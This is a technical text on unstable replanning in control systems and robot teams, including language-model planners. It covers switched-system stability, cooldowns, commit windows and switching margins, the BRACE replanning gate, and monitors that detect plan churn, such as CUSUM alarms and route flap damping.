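Planners that share equipment can cause one another to revise their plans. Suppose two planners each send 40 units along one of two identical power lines, whose costs rise with load. Both start on the first line, detect that the second is empty and therefore cheaper, and switch. In the next cycle the first line is empty, so both switch back. Each planner responds correctly to its latest reading, but neither accounts for the other's response. If only one had switched, each line would carry 40 units at the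 same cost, and neither planner would switch again.

A single robot can have the same problem if it has two planners. Howard gives the example of a local planner that chooses a short, slightly risky path and a global planner that chooses a detour. If the robot always follows the latest recommendation, it may start on the detour, turn toward the shortcut, and then turn back. Better estimates may not fix this, because the planners can differ in how much risk they allow or how far ahead they plan.

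Rodriguez and Novas cite research on factories run by many software agents, in which greater nervousness made the system more responsive but also less predictable, and eventually chaotic.

### When switching itself causes growth

Alternating between two controllers can also make the equipment unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. A controller is stable if any deviation from the target eventually shrinks to zero. In *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems*, Liberzon and Morse (1999) survey when systems remain stable under arbitrary switching and, when they don't, which switching sequences keep them stable.

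TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives a standard example. Let x and y be two deviations from the target, such as a temperature error and a flow error. Under the first controller,

- x changes at the rate −x + 10y;
- y changes at the rate −100x − y.

Under the second controller,

- x changes at the rate −x + 100y;
- y changes at the rate −10x − y.

Both systems have eigenvalues of −1 ± 31.6i. The imaginary part makes the state circle the target, and the negative real part makes it move inward. With either controller alone, the state gets 18% closer to the target with every full turn.

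But the spirals have different shapes. The first is about three times as tall as it is wide, and the second is about three times as wide as it is tall. Suppose the first controller runs whenever x and y have opposite signs, and the second runs whenever they have the same sign. Each controller then runs only during the quarter turns in which its spiral moves away from the target. From (0, 1), the second controller takes the state to about (3, 0). The first then takes it to about (0, −9), the second to (−27, 0), and the first to (0, 82). The deviation is 82 times larger after one turn, which takes only 0.2 time units.

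Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, explain that frequent switching adds energy faster than the system can absorb it. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007), in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, note that switching between stable systems is safe if it is slow enough. In this example, running each controller for at least 1.16 time units, or about six turns, before switching guarantees that the deviation shrinks in the long run.

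Engineers therefore cannot establish stability by testing each controller separately. Testing repeating switching patterns may not be enough either. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that a system can be stable under every repeating pattern without being guaranteed stable under arbitrary switching.

The example applies when a new plan changes how the equipment reacts to errors, for instance by selecting a different control mode. If the planner only changes the target temperature of one stable, linear controller, and the targets stay within fixed limits, the deviations cannot grow without bound. The plant may still keep oscillating, which wears out its valves.

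### When planning takes too long

Language-model planners can also become unstable because they take time to respond. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You et al., 2026) describes robots that send a language model the task, recent actions, failures and messages from other robots each time they replan. This history lengthens the prompt, and longer prompts take more time to process. If the new plan is out of date when it arrives, the robot has to replan again with a longer prompt.

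They model the length of the prompt in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. It is the initial length plus everything that each robot has added at every step. Suppose four robots start with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and each adds 50 tokens per step. After 100 steps, the prompt contains

1,000 + 4 × 50 × 100 = 21,000 tokens.

The work in the model's attention layers, which relate the tokens to one another, grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt 21 times as long needs about 441 times as much attention work. The total time grows less than this because other parts of the model scale differently, but the calls still become slower.

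If each replanning call causes an average of r further calls, and r is below 1, a single disturbance leads to an average of 1 / (1 − r) calls. That is 2 calls at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9. At r = 1, the average is infinite. The value of r may rise during a task because longer prompts make late answers more common, so a planner that works well in a short test can fail in a long task.

Liu and colleagues measured these delays on three simulation platforms. In a navigation task with a 2.5-second deadline for each call, 85.5% of calls were late when the robots replanned without a limit on prompt length. The robots still completed every task, so an operator who looked only at the success rate would have missed the delays. The late-call rate shows that planning was too slow, but it doesn't measure how many late calls led to another call.

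In a harder task, the robots failed when they replanned without such a limit, but they also failed when they kept a frozen plan.

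## How can replanning be limited, and what does the limit cost?

A robot team can fail if it never revises its plan or if it revises it constantly, so the operator has to decide when the plan may change and by how much. The table lists the main limits, which the operator can combine.

| Limit | Rule | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooldown | Wait at least δ cycles between calls to the planner | At most one call every δ cycles | A change just after a call has to wait |
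| Commit window | Follow a new plan for at least ω cycles | Every plan lasts at least ω cycles | A bad plan lasts as long as a good one |
| Margin to switch | Replace the plan only if the new one promises to save more than m | No cycles of switches, if m is large enough | The plant forgoes smaller savings |
| Frozen horizon | Never change the next F steps | Crews and suppliers can rely on F steps | No revision takes effect for F steps |
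| Penalty on changes | Add the cost of a revision to the cost that the planner minimizes | A revision has to promise more than it costs | Someone has to put a price on changes |
| Plan repair | Change only what no longer works | Much of the old plan survives, if a local repair exists | A fresh plan might be better |
| Event trigger | Call the planner only after a listed event | No revision without an event | The list may be incomplete |

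### Cooldowns and commit windows

If a plant runs 15-minute cycles, a cooldown of four cycles cuts calls to the planner from 96 a day to 24. For the two near-tied routes in the previous section, consecutive choices would still differ 44% of the time, so the plant would switch routes about 10 times a day instead of 41. If demand jumps just after a call, the planner can't respond for almost an hour.

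A commit window starts when the plan changes, so a call that confirms the current plan does not restart it. This limit is particularly useful when actions take time to show results. The warehouse with a three-cycle delivery time kept ordering 120 units because its stock was still 20 short. If its planner had planned orders of 120, 100 and 100 units and the warehouse had followed that plan for three cycles, the extra 20 units would have arrived before the next revision, and the stock would not have overshot. With a two-cycle window, the planner would have ordered too much once more.

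An operator can also let the planner run during the window without adopting its plans. This uses computing time, but it shows how much the latest plan would save, which helps the operator decide whether to end the window early.

### A margin that excludes cycles

Suppose the true cost of each plan stays fixed and every estimate is within ε of the true cost. The wrapper replaces plan A with plan B only if

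estimate for B < estimate for A − m.

B's true cost is at most ε above its estimate, and A's estimate is at most ε above its true cost. It follows that

true cost of B < true cost of A − (m − 2ε).

If m is above 2ε, every switch lowers the true cost. The plant can therefore never return to a plan it has left, because that plan would have to cost less than it did before. This rules out alternating between two plans and longer cycles, however many plans the planner compares. Setting m above 2ε also limits the total number of switches. With ε = 0.5 and m = 1.5, each switch saves more than 0.5, so a plant whose first plan costs 10 more than the best one will switch fewer than 20 times.

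The two routes had true costs of 100.0 and 100.2, each estimated with an error of up to 0.5. With a margin just above 1, a plant on the lower-cost route never leaves it. A plant on the other route switches only when the errors make the difference look larger than 1. This happens in about 2% of cycles, so the switch takes about 50 cycles on average and the delay adds about 10 to the total cost. In general, with a margin of m and errors of up to ε, the planner can keep a plan that costs up to m + 2ε more than the best one.

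True costs change in a real plant. The plant can then return to an earlier plan, but only after the costs of the two plans have shifted relative to each other by more than 2(m − 2ε). With the same margin of 1.5, the shift must exceed 1, so noise alone cannot cause the return. If the errors have no firm upper limit, a margin makes cycles rare but can't rule them out. Averaging several estimates reduces random errors and allows a smaller margin, but it delays the planner's response to real changes.

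The bound also requires the planner to compare whole plans. The robot that moved between cells A and B compared only neighboring cells, and its danger scores contained no errors. Howard suggests a small penalty for undoing the last move. In this example the penalty must exceed 0.3, because A scores 0.1 and the best alternative from B scores 0.4.

### How long to wait between controllers

A margin keeps the plan's cost from cycling, but it doesn't protect equipment that becomes unstable when two controllers alternate. That equipment needs a limit on how often the controller changes.

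Let V measure the equipment's deviation from its target. Each controller has its own version of V, which shrinks at a rate of λ per cycle while that controller runs. At a switch, the measure can increase by a factor of at most μ because the two versions differ. After T cycles with n switches,

V ≤ μⁿ × e^(−λT) × starting value.

If the switches are τ cycles apart on average, n is about T/τ. The bound then shrinks over time if

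τ > ln μ / λ.

This is the average dwell-time condition of Hespanha and Morse. With μ = 4 and λ = 0.2 per cycle, it requires about seven cycles between switches (1.39 / 0.2 = 6.9). If the plant switches every five cycles, the bound grows by a factor of 4 × e⁻¹ = 1.47 from one switch to the next. If it switches every ten, the bound shrinks by a factor of 0.54. For the two spiraling controllers in the previous section, μ is 10 and λ is 2 per time unit, so the condition requires just over 1.15 time units between switches, and the 1.16 given there is enough.

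The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so the equipment may still be stable when the bound grows. An operator who can't calculate μ and λ exactly can use cautious values, which make the wait longer.

The condition limits only the average switching rate, so it permits a few quick switches during an emergency. For example, if the operator allows three switches above the average rate and all three happen at once, the bound can grow by a factor of up to 4³ = 64 before it starts to shrink. The deviation still disappears eventually, but it may violate a hard constraint first, so the wrapper has to check hard constraints separately.

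### Freezing schedules and charging for changes

Factories have tried to limit revisions for decades. In the five-week ordering example, the first order kept switching between 100 and 40 units. Freezing it at 100 gives the supplier a first order that doesn't change, but raises the cost of the cheapest five-week plan from 400 to 410, or 2.5%.

*Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons* (1987) similarly found in simulations that freezing up to half of the planning horizon had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs under a wide range of conditions. An order-based rule, which freezes a fixed number of orders however many weeks they cover, gave better results than a period-based rule, which freezes a fixed number of weeks.

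Freezing becomes a problem if demand changes within the frozen part of the plan. Suppose customers want 90 units in week 2 instead of 60. If the factory has frozen both weeks, its order of 100 units has to cover demand for 130, so it runs 30 short.

Blackburn, Kropp and Millen simulated five remedies in *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* (1986):

- freezing the schedule within the planning horizon;
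- ordering parts exactly as needed at every stage below the finished product;
- holding safety stocks;
- forecasting beyond the planning horizon;
- adding a cost for changes to the schedule.

Freezing and the cost for changes did best under most conditions. Safety stocks and exact ordering were not cost-effective. These experiments covered only revisions caused by the planning horizon moving forward. They left out uncertain demand, supply and delivery times, so they do not contradict the earlier example, in which one spare motor would have covered the need for an extra pump.

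A penalty for changing the plan works like a margin that depends on the size of the revision. Suppose the old plan has a refill of 5, the best refill is now 7, and the planner chooses the refill u that minimizes (u − 7)² plus the penalty. If the penalty is 4 × |u − 5|, the planner keeps 5, as it would for any best refill within 2 units of the old one. If the penalty is the squared change from the previous plan, the planner moves to 6, then to 6.5 in the next cycle, and continues toward 7. The absolute penalty stops small revisions, while the squared one spreads a large revision over many small ones. A supplier would probably prefer the absolute penalty, and a valve that must not move abruptly might need the squared one.

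The penalty should reflect how disruptive a change is. Moving a delivery due tomorrow disrupts more work than moving one due next month, so the penalty can be higher for the nearest steps. A frozen horizon is the extreme case, with an infinite penalty on the first steps and none on the rest.

### Repairing the old plan

A planner can start from the old plan and fix what no longer works, instead of making a new plan and penalizing its differences from the old one. Suppose a plant plans to service six chillers, one per day, and the part for Tuesday's chiller won't arrive until Thursday. A repair swaps Tuesday's and Thursday's jobs and leaves the other four unchanged. A planner that starts from scratch might find an equally good order that moves all six.

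In a 2006 paper on plan stability, Fox and co-authors found that repair kept the new plan closer to the old one than replanning did, and could also be faster. But a series of local repairs can preserve a plan whose overall structure no longer makes sense, so a plant that relies on repair should occasionally compare the repaired plan with one made from scratch.

*Learning-Guided Rolling Horizon Optimization for Long-Horizon Flexible Job-Shop Scheduling* (Li, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea to save computing time. The software schedules the next group of factory operations, carries out the earliest ones, and then replans the rest together with new arrivals. Many of the replanned operations stayed on the same machine, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict which ones would. The software keeps those machine assignments and optimizes everything else.

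This cut the solving time by up to 54% and also improved the schedules, because the solver has a time limit and can search a smaller problem more thoroughly. The schedule gets worse if the network fixes an assignment that should change, whereas failing to fix one that could have stayed only makes the solver take longer. Li and colleagues can shift the balance between these errors in training. Their method fixes machines but not starting times, so crews may still see the times change in every round.

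### A replanning gate for robots

Liu and colleagues combined several of these limits in BRACE, a program that decides when robots may call a language-model planner. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. In each step, BRACE permits a call if

trigger ∧ (Δ ≥ δ) ∧ (κ ≥ ω),

where ∧ means "and", Δ is the number of steps since the last call, and κ is the number of steps since the plan last changed. The thresholds δ and ω are the cooldown and the commit window. A trigger can be a regular timer, a failure such as an action that keeps going wrong, or a hazard signal. If any condition is false, the robots continue with the current plan.

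When failures persist, an override can relax both the cooldown and the commit window, and let the planner use a longer prompt. Without overrides, the formula guarantees the minimum spacing between calls and between plan changes. Liu and colleagues do not claim that this spacing makes the whole system stable.

BRACE also works with a compression method that shortens the planner's prompt. A small network scores each token's importance, and the software removes low-scoring tokens but always keeps the beginning and the most recent part of the prompt. In the Habitat navigation simulator, BRACE with compression reduced the share of calls that missed their deadline from 85.5% to 4.7%.

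| Version | Late calls, navigation (2.5-second deadline) | Late calls, passing a shoe (0.25-second deadline) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85.5% | 100% |
| BRACE without compression | 85.3% | 50% |
| Compression without BRACE | 3.6% | 100% |
| Both | 4.7% | 50% |

In navigation, compression accounted for the whole improvement. It shortened the average prompt from 235 tokens to 20, while the gate made almost no difference. The scoring network probably mattered little too, because the method always keeps 4 tokens from the beginning and at least 16 recent ones, which already add up to 20. Keeping only the latest 20 tokens worked just as well, with no late calls and equally efficient routes.

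The result was the opposite when two robots had to pass a shoe between them. Compression shortened the calls, but the slowest 5% still took over 1.2 seconds, far beyond the deadline. BRACE without compression halved the share of late calls and cut the robots' waiting time from 9.1 to 4.2 seconds. Adding compression cut it further to 3.5 seconds. These figures come from only ten runs per version.

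The best evidence for the complete system comes from a harder version of the shoe task. Robots with both BRACE and compression succeeded in 80% of runs, while robots with neither always failed. But the robots with both called the planner more often, 36.8 times per run compared with 30.4, so the improvement did not come from replanning less. Faster calls or better timing could explain it, and the comparison does not separate the two.

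Liu and colleagues also varied the cooldown and the commit window in a simplified simulation where robots could block one another. The software added up evidence of a deadlock over a certain number of steps and then triggered a new plan.

| Cooldown | Commit window | Steps of evidence | Success | Calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No BRACE | No BRACE | No BRACE | 5.0% | 167 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 98.3% | 14 |
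| 3 | 0 | 1 | 81.7% | 23 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 75.0% | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 78.3% | 22 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 25.0% | 96 |

BRACE performed best with no cooldown or commit window, although Liu and colleagues credit modest values of both with the improvement over the version without BRACE. With both set to zero, the gate lets every trigger through, so the drop from 167 calls to 14 must come from the way BRACE detects and resolves deadlocks. Adding a cooldown or a commit window lowered the success rate and increased the number of calls, probably because the gate also blocked calls that would have resolved a deadlock, so the deadlock continued and set off more triggers. These tests apparently ran without the overrides, which might have prevented some of this.

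Small tests on a real robot arm showed the same pattern as the harder shoe task. In 25 attempts to pick up fruit, the arm succeeded twice with a single plan, six times with unrestricted replanning, and ten times with BRACE and compression. When it had to push a T-shaped block into place, it succeeded zero, three and eight times, respectively. Here BRACE with compression called the planner about 40% less often than unrestricted replanning. Its four or five additional successes over unrestricted replanning in 25 attempts could be due to chance.

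### When replanning is worthwhile

The studies disagree about how much frequent replanning helps. In *Bayesian dynamic scheduling of multipurpose batch processes under incomplete look-ahead information*, Zheng, Li and Li (2026) simulated chemical plants in which several products share equipment, and found that more frequent rescheduling did not necessarily reduce long-term costs. Planners of such plants learn of many disturbances only shortly in advance. For example, a supplier may report a late delivery 24 hours ahead, while the schedule covers a week.

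One proposed method uses probabilities to decide when to reschedule. If a task runs two hours late, the software updates the probability that each later batch will be disrupted. It reschedules only when the likely impact becomes unacceptable, and it starts from the existing schedule. On four benchmark problems, the method had lower long-term costs and made fewer disruptive changes than building a new schedule from scratch at fixed intervals. In some scenarios, it was cheaper than fixed intervals at every frequency. Because the method changes both when and how the plant reschedules, the comparison does not isolate the trigger's effect.

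Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BOLT*, studied a simulated factory that moves prefabricated rooms between workstations with a few heavy transporters. When the duration of each task varied by up to 30%, keeping the original schedule gave results within 0.7% of those from replanning. A gain this small would rarely justify changing the crews' work. For breakdowns, their learned scheduler produced a new plan in 7 to 14 seconds, whereas a conventional solver given 10 seconds could only return the old plan with later start times.

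A robot arm needed much more frequent replanning. In *Planning as Descent*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2025) trained a planner to move a cube to a target position in simulation. The planner generates a sequence of 80 future states, and a second network converts the first N transitions into movements. The arm carries these out without corrections and then replans. Increasing N from 1 to 16 reduced planning time from 100 to 10 milliseconds per step, but the arm failed more often.

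The effect depended on the training data. A planner trained on varied, clumsy movements succeeded in 98% of attempts when it replanned after every step and in 90% when it replanned after every fourth. For a planner trained on consistently skilled movements, success dropped from 95% to 64%, and to 10% when it replanned after every sixteenth step. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the skilled examples included no recoveries from mistakes for the planner to learn from. An operator whose logs contain only normal operation might therefore have to replan more often.

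These results are compatible if the value of replanning depends on how quickly an old plan goes wrong. In the factory, the planned order of work can still make sense when some tasks run late. In the robot arm, each small error changes the starting point of the next movement. A plant where conventional controllers keep temperatures at the planner's targets is probably more like the factory, because the controllers correct small errors without a new plan.

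A simple model shows how to choose the interval. Suppose each revision costs c, and every cycle since the last revision adds a to the cost per cycle. If the plant replans every N cycles, the average cost per cycle is

c/N + a(N − 1)/2,

which is lowest at N = √(2c/a). With c = 8 and a = 0.25, the best interval is eight cycles. If the plan goes wrong 16 times as fast, so that a = 4, the best interval is two cycles. Operators can estimate a from records or simulation by comparing old plans with what a new plan would have achieved.

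Replanning can also fail to help. In one Habitat test, robots that never called the language model reached their goal in 53.3% of runs. Robots that called it 4.5 times per run had the same success rate but took about 17 seconds longer. An operator should therefore check whether the planner improves on the existing controller before setting limits on replanning.

### Letting urgent revisions through

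Any limit on replanning can delay an urgent revision to the plan. Applying the limit only to the planner solves this for hard constraints, because the wrapper still checks every action in every cycle.

Suppose the tank is at level 40 and the planner has committed to a refill of 5 per cycle for eight cycles when demand jumps from 5 to 10. The level falls to 35, 30 and then 25. The safety filter then rejects another refill of 5 and raises it, in whole units, to 6, then 9, then 10 over the next three cycles. The level settles at 20 and never breaks the limit. If the commit window also prevented the filter from changing the refill, the level would fall to 15 in the fifth cycle.

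The filter keeps the tank safe, but the level stays at its lower limit until the window ends, with no reserve if demand exceeds its assumed maximum. A new plan in the second cycle could have kept the level higher. An operator may therefore want exceptions that let the planner replan early, even though the hard constraints don't require them.

Hazard signals are an obvious exception to the replanning limits, but they may occur too often for the exception to be useful. When Liu and colleagues simulated eight vehicles at an intersection without BRACE, 54% of replanning triggers were signals of an unsafe situation. Exempting all of them would leave the limits applying to fewer than half of the triggers. A stricter exception would bypass the limits only when the wrapper finds that one of the plan's next steps is no longer admissible.

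Waiting for repeated failures is more selective, but it delays the response. Liu and colleagues examined 47 cases in which BRACE had blocked a trigger. The commit window blocked 13 of these triggers, and the robots recovered soon after each block, but an override had also opened the gate in all 13 cases. The cooldown blocked the other 34. The robots recovered in 23 of those cases, and an override opened the gate in 25. This suggests that the overrides are essential to the method. An override also permits a longer prompt, which can slow the call just when the robots need a quick answer.

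In the intersection tests, BRACE with compression reduced late calls from 100% to 4.7%, but near misses rose from 24.7 to 29.2 per run. Neither version had a collision in ten runs. In smaller tests with one, two and four vehicles, the minimum distance was 2% to 15% shorter with BRACE. The cause could be blocked triggers, information lost in compression or chance, since no test separated them. An operator who limits replanning should measure these safety margins as well as late calls.

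A plan can also include the conditions it depends on. The tank's plan might include an expected demand range of 3 to 7. The first reading of 10 would then be enough to end the commit window and allow a new plan in the second cycle, two cycles before the safety filter would otherwise have to act. The ranges should cover ordinary variation, because ranges that are too narrow trigger this exception constantly.

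A large predicted saving is a weaker reason for an exception, because the prediction comes from the planner. If the planner's estimate for each plan can be wrong by up to ε, the predicted saving must exceed 2ε before it is certain to be real. A faulty planner could also declare an emergency in every cycle, so the emergency signal should come from the sensors or the wrapper, not the planner.

Some limits allow no exceptions because the equipment imposes them. A chiller may need a minimum running time, and the hot-water valve described earlier had to hold each setting for three seconds. The wrapper's safe set has to account for these limits. For instance, if the tank's valve had to stay at 0 for three more cycles, the lowest safe level after a refill of 0 would rise from 28 to 58.

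Exceptional calls need their own limit. If the wrapper rejects a plan and immediately calls the planner again, a faulty planner can keep triggering new calls indefinitely, and repeated proposals can raise the risk that the wrapper accepts a plan it should reject. The operator can allow a small number of exceptional calls per hour and use the fallback after that.

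## How does a monitor recognise unstable replanning?

Cooldowns, commit windows and margins apply to every revision. An operator who wants to tighten them only when a plan becomes unstable needs a monitor that detects instability. The main difficulty is that the size of a revision is an unreliable sign of instability, because a large revision may be the right response to a fault and small revisions in every cycle may occur when nothing has changed.

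### What to log

A log of the actions that reached the equipment is not enough. In the tank example, the refill can stay at 5 in every cycle while the published plan keeps changing. For each call to the planner, the log should contain:

- the whole plan, with the time at which each step is due;
- the trigger, such as a timer, a failed action or a new reading;
- the inputs, the model version and any random seed, so that engineers can repeat the call;
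- the predicted cost of the new plan, and of the old plan under the same inputs;
- the cost that followed;
- any corrections by the wrapper;
- the time the planner took.

The last two items help explain revisions. If the wrapper keeps correcting the planner's first step, each new plan starts from a state that differs from the one predicted in the previous plan. A slow planner can revise its plans for a similar reason, because they are based on old readings.

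### How much did the plan change?

Suppose the tank's planner publishes four refills at a time. Demand is steady at 5 until a reading of 10 arrives in cycle 5.

| Plan made in cycle | Latest demand | Refills planned | Cycles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5, 5, 9, 9 | 1–4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 2–5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5, 5, 9, 9 | 3–6 |
| 4 | 5 | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 4–7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9, 10, 10, 10 | 5–8 |

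The simplest measure is the number of revisions per window, which is four in these five cycles. It counts a tiny correction and a complete rewrite equally.

The share of steps edited measures the extent of a revision:

share edited = edit distance / number of steps compared.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. Howard applies this measure to the first few steps of a robot's path. In cycle 2, the old and new plans both cover cycles 2 to 4. The refills for those cycles change from 5, 9, 9 to 5, 5, 1, so two of the three steps (67%) differ.

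Edit distance is most useful for ordered jobs. If a plant services five chillers in the order A, B, C, D, E and a revision moves A to the end, every position changes. But the revision takes only one deletion and one insertion, so the share edited is 40%.

The monitor has to compare steps that are due at the same time. If the planner published 5, 5, 9, 9 in every cycle, a monitor that compared steps by their position in the plan would find no change, even though the increase to 9 would always be two cycles away and would never happen.

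For quantities, the size of the change also matters, and a change to the next step usually disrupts more work than a later one. A weighted measure accounts for both:

weighted change = |change in next step| + α|change in the step after| + α²|change in the third step| + …,

with α between 0 and 1. Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu proposed a measure of this type for factory schedules in 1988, and in 1996 Kimms applied stability measures to capacity expansion and lot sizing as well. With α = 0.5, the revision in cycle 2 scores 0 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 4.

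This number depends on the units and the size of the plant. *Analytical Planning Stability Research* (Inderfurth, 2024) describes measures that divide the change by the largest possible change, so that stability always lies between 0 and 1. If each refill could change by up to 12, the largest total change over three steps is 36. The revision in cycle 2 changes the refills by 12 in total, so its stability is 1 − 12/36 = 0.67.

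| Revision | Share edited | Total change | Weighted change | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 67% | 12 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Cycle 5 | 100% | 22 | 10.75 | 0.39 |

The revision in cycle 5 is the most sensible, because it is the only one that responds to a real change in demand. It also has the worst value on every measure, so a monitor that used only these measures would flag it as the most unstable.

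The choice of measure can also hide churn. Inderfurth distinguishes changes in quantity from changes in whether an order takes place. The tank receives some water in every cycle of every plan, so by the second measure all five plans are perfectly stable. This measure would suit a supplier whose main cost is sending a truck, but not one who needs to know how much water to load.

The normal level of stability also differs between plants. Inderfurth reports calculations for a common rule that orders in fixed batches. At the least favorable batch size, the second measure fell to 57% when demand varied a lot and to 87% when it varied less. An alarm threshold of 70% could therefore be reasonable for a plant with steadier demand but cause constant alarms in one where demand varies a lot.

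### Repeated cycles and progress

Some unstable plans return to the same few states. To detect such plans, the monitor keeps the latest states in a buffer and checks whether each one matches the state two or three cycles earlier. Real readings seldom match exactly, so the check needs a tolerance.

Research on language-model agents has produced more exact definitions. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat if the agent calls the same tool with the same arguments and gets the same result. In one example, an agent counting clusters of servers searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found as visited, so each search returned the same server. The same call with a new result is not a repeat, because it adds information.

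*TIDE* (2026) distinguishes cycles from loops. An agent that goes from A to B and back to A has completed a cycle, which may be useful if it then tries C. If it immediately repeats the same cycle, *TIDE* counts a loop.

A monitor that compares only the names of function calls can mistake normal repetition for a cycle, since a program that orders from ten suppliers may call the same function ten times. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) first looks for a repeating pattern of calls, then checks whether their content is similar enough to confirm a cycle.

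Neither repetition nor a lack of new information is always a fault in a plant. A controller that reads a steady tank level every 15 minutes should get the same result each time. The monitor therefore also needs a measure of progress:

progress per revision = reduction in distance to the goal / number of revisions.

If a delivery robot starts 12 meters from its goal and is still 10 meters away after eight revisions, it has gained an average of 0.25 meters per revision. A plant that only has to hold a temperature has no such distance to measure, so its monitor has to use the savings from revisions instead.

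### Promised and realized gains

When a planner replaces a plan, it predicts a saving:

promised gain = predicted cost of the old plan − predicted cost of the new plan.

The two near-tied power routes show why the monitor should add up the estimated gains from each revision. The planner estimated that switching to the second route would gain 0.4 and that switching back would gain 0.6. The two revisions had a total estimated gain of 1.0 but returned the grid to its original route. If the true costs have not changed, returning to the same plan saves nothing, so the whole 1.0 is estimation error.

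When the plan does not return to its starting point, the realized gain is harder to measure because the old plan never ran. Engineers can estimate what the old plan would have cost by simulating it with the demand that actually occurred. The simulator should be independent of the planner's model, or it may repeat that model's error.

Howard suggests a simpler check, which raises an alarm if the ratio of realized to predicted cost stays high. This detects problems such as an icy floor missing from the planner's map. But a high ratio does not necessarily mean bad decisions. A planner that underestimates every plan's cost by 20% still ranks the plans correctly.

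### Telling justified revision from churn

In *Bridging Short and Mid-Term Demand Forecasting in the Semiconductor Industry*, Schuster, Ehm and colleagues (2017) argue that planners should keep the forecast fluctuation that reflects customer demand and remove what the planning method adds, rather than minimize all fluctuation. The chip maker they studied plans the next 26 weeks week by week, and later periods by month and in broader product groups. Forecasts can therefore jump where the two plans meet, even if no customer has changed an order. Their formula mainly measures fluctuation within a single plan, but the same distinction applies to changes between successive plans.

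A monitor can start by comparing the change in the plan with the change in the inputs. In cycle 5 of the tank example, demand changed by 5 and the weighted change in the plan was 10.75, or about 2.2 per unit of demand. In the three earlier revisions, the plan changed by 4 while demand did not change. If there are several inputs, the monitor can divide each input's change by its usual variation, then add the results.

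A large response to a small change does not prove churn. In the factory example, one extra pump brought forward two large orders because the factory had no spare motor. The right amount of sensitivity can also change during a task. *Spatial Attention* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a robot's action probabilities react to small changes in its observations. This sensitivity rose when the robot grasped or inserted an object, where small errors matter most. Replanning more often in those phases and less often in others raised success rates without increasing the average number of calls. A monitor with one fixed limit on sensitivity could therefore raise alarms in the phases where frequent replanning helps.

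Replaying the planner gives stronger evidence. Engineers take a logged call and run it again, on a copy that has no connection to the equipment, in several ways:

1. With the same inputs but different random seeds. If the plans differ, the planner's own randomness can cause revisions.
2. With the old readings but the new time and history. If the plan changes, the new readings did not cause the revision.
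3. With readings that vary within the sensor's known error. If the plan changes, it depends on differences that the sensor cannot measure reliably.

For example, if replays show the 60:40 split described earlier between two plans, and the live plan changes about half the time, randomness is enough to explain the churn. Replays with the original seed would hide this randomness because they would reproduce the original plan.

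The engineers should then score the old and new plans on the same new inputs. A revision is justified if the old plan now scores worse than the new one by more than the penalty for switching, even if the planner would sometimes have produced a different plan. Replays cannot detect a mistake that the planner makes every time, so the engineers still need to compare predicted gains with realized gains.

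### From measures to alarms

A simple alarm rule applies a threshold over a sliding window. For the tank, the monitor might raise an alarm when three revisions within four cycles each edit more than half of the plan while demand changes by less than 1. The revisions in cycles 2, 3 and 4 meet these conditions, so the alarm starts in cycle 4. Howard's rule for plan churn similarly requires many revisions, large edits and a negligible predicted improvement.

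Operators can also set the threshold from recent history, such as the level the plant exceeded on only 1% of the last 90 days. This threshold adapts to the seasons, but it also rises if the planner slowly gets worse. A second, fixed threshold limits this drift.

Window rules miss churn that stays just below the threshold. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

new sum = max(0, old sum + x − k).

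Here x is the latest measurement and k is the amount the operator considers normal. The alarm starts when the cumulative sum exceeds a limit h. In this example, x is the share of the plan edited when the inputs have not changed, and 0 otherwise, with k = 0.3 and h = 1. The tank's revisions bring the sum to 0.37, 0.73 and 1.10, so this alarm also starts in cycle 4. If each revision edited only a third of the plan, the window rule would never trigger an alarm, but the cumulative sum would exceed 1 after 31 cycles. A higher h causes fewer false alarms but a longer delay before detection.

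Temporal logic expresses rules about the order and timing of events. Let c mean that the planner revised the plan without a change in the inputs. The rule

□(c → □[1,3] ¬c)

requires that whenever c happens, it does not happen again in the next three cycles. The tank's planner breaks the rule in cycle 3. Temporal logic can also detect too little revision. If d means that demand has left the range the plan expects, and r means that the planner revises the plan, the rule

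□(d → ◇[0,2] r)

requires a revision within two cycles of d. Such rules are easy to audit because they state exactly what counts as a violation. But a single noisy reading can break them, so the definitions of c and d need tolerances.

### A decaying score, and what happened on the internet

Another option is a score that rises with every change and then decays. Suppose each change adds 1,000 points and the score halves every 15 minutes. The alarm starts when the score exceeds 2,000 and ends when it drops below 750.

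If the plan changes every five minutes, the score is 1,000 after the first change and 1,794 after the second. It decays to 1,424 before the third change raises it to 2,424, which triggers the alarm 10 minutes after the first change. If the plan doesn't change again, the alarm ends about 25 minutes later. If the plan changes every half hour, only a quarter of the score remains by the next change, so the score approaches 1,333 and never triggers the alarm.

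With these settings, the alarm would never start in a plant with 15-minute decision cycles, because the score would approach 2,000 without exceeding it even if the plan changed in every cycle. With a half-life of 45 minutes, the alarm would start at the third consecutive change, as it does in the five-minute example.

The numbers come from internet routing, where they were common defaults for a method called route flap damping. Routers exchange information about which networks they can reach and by what path, so a route that keeps disappearing and returning forces other routers to recalculate their paths. With damping, a router keeps a score for each route and ignores a route while that route's alarm lasts.

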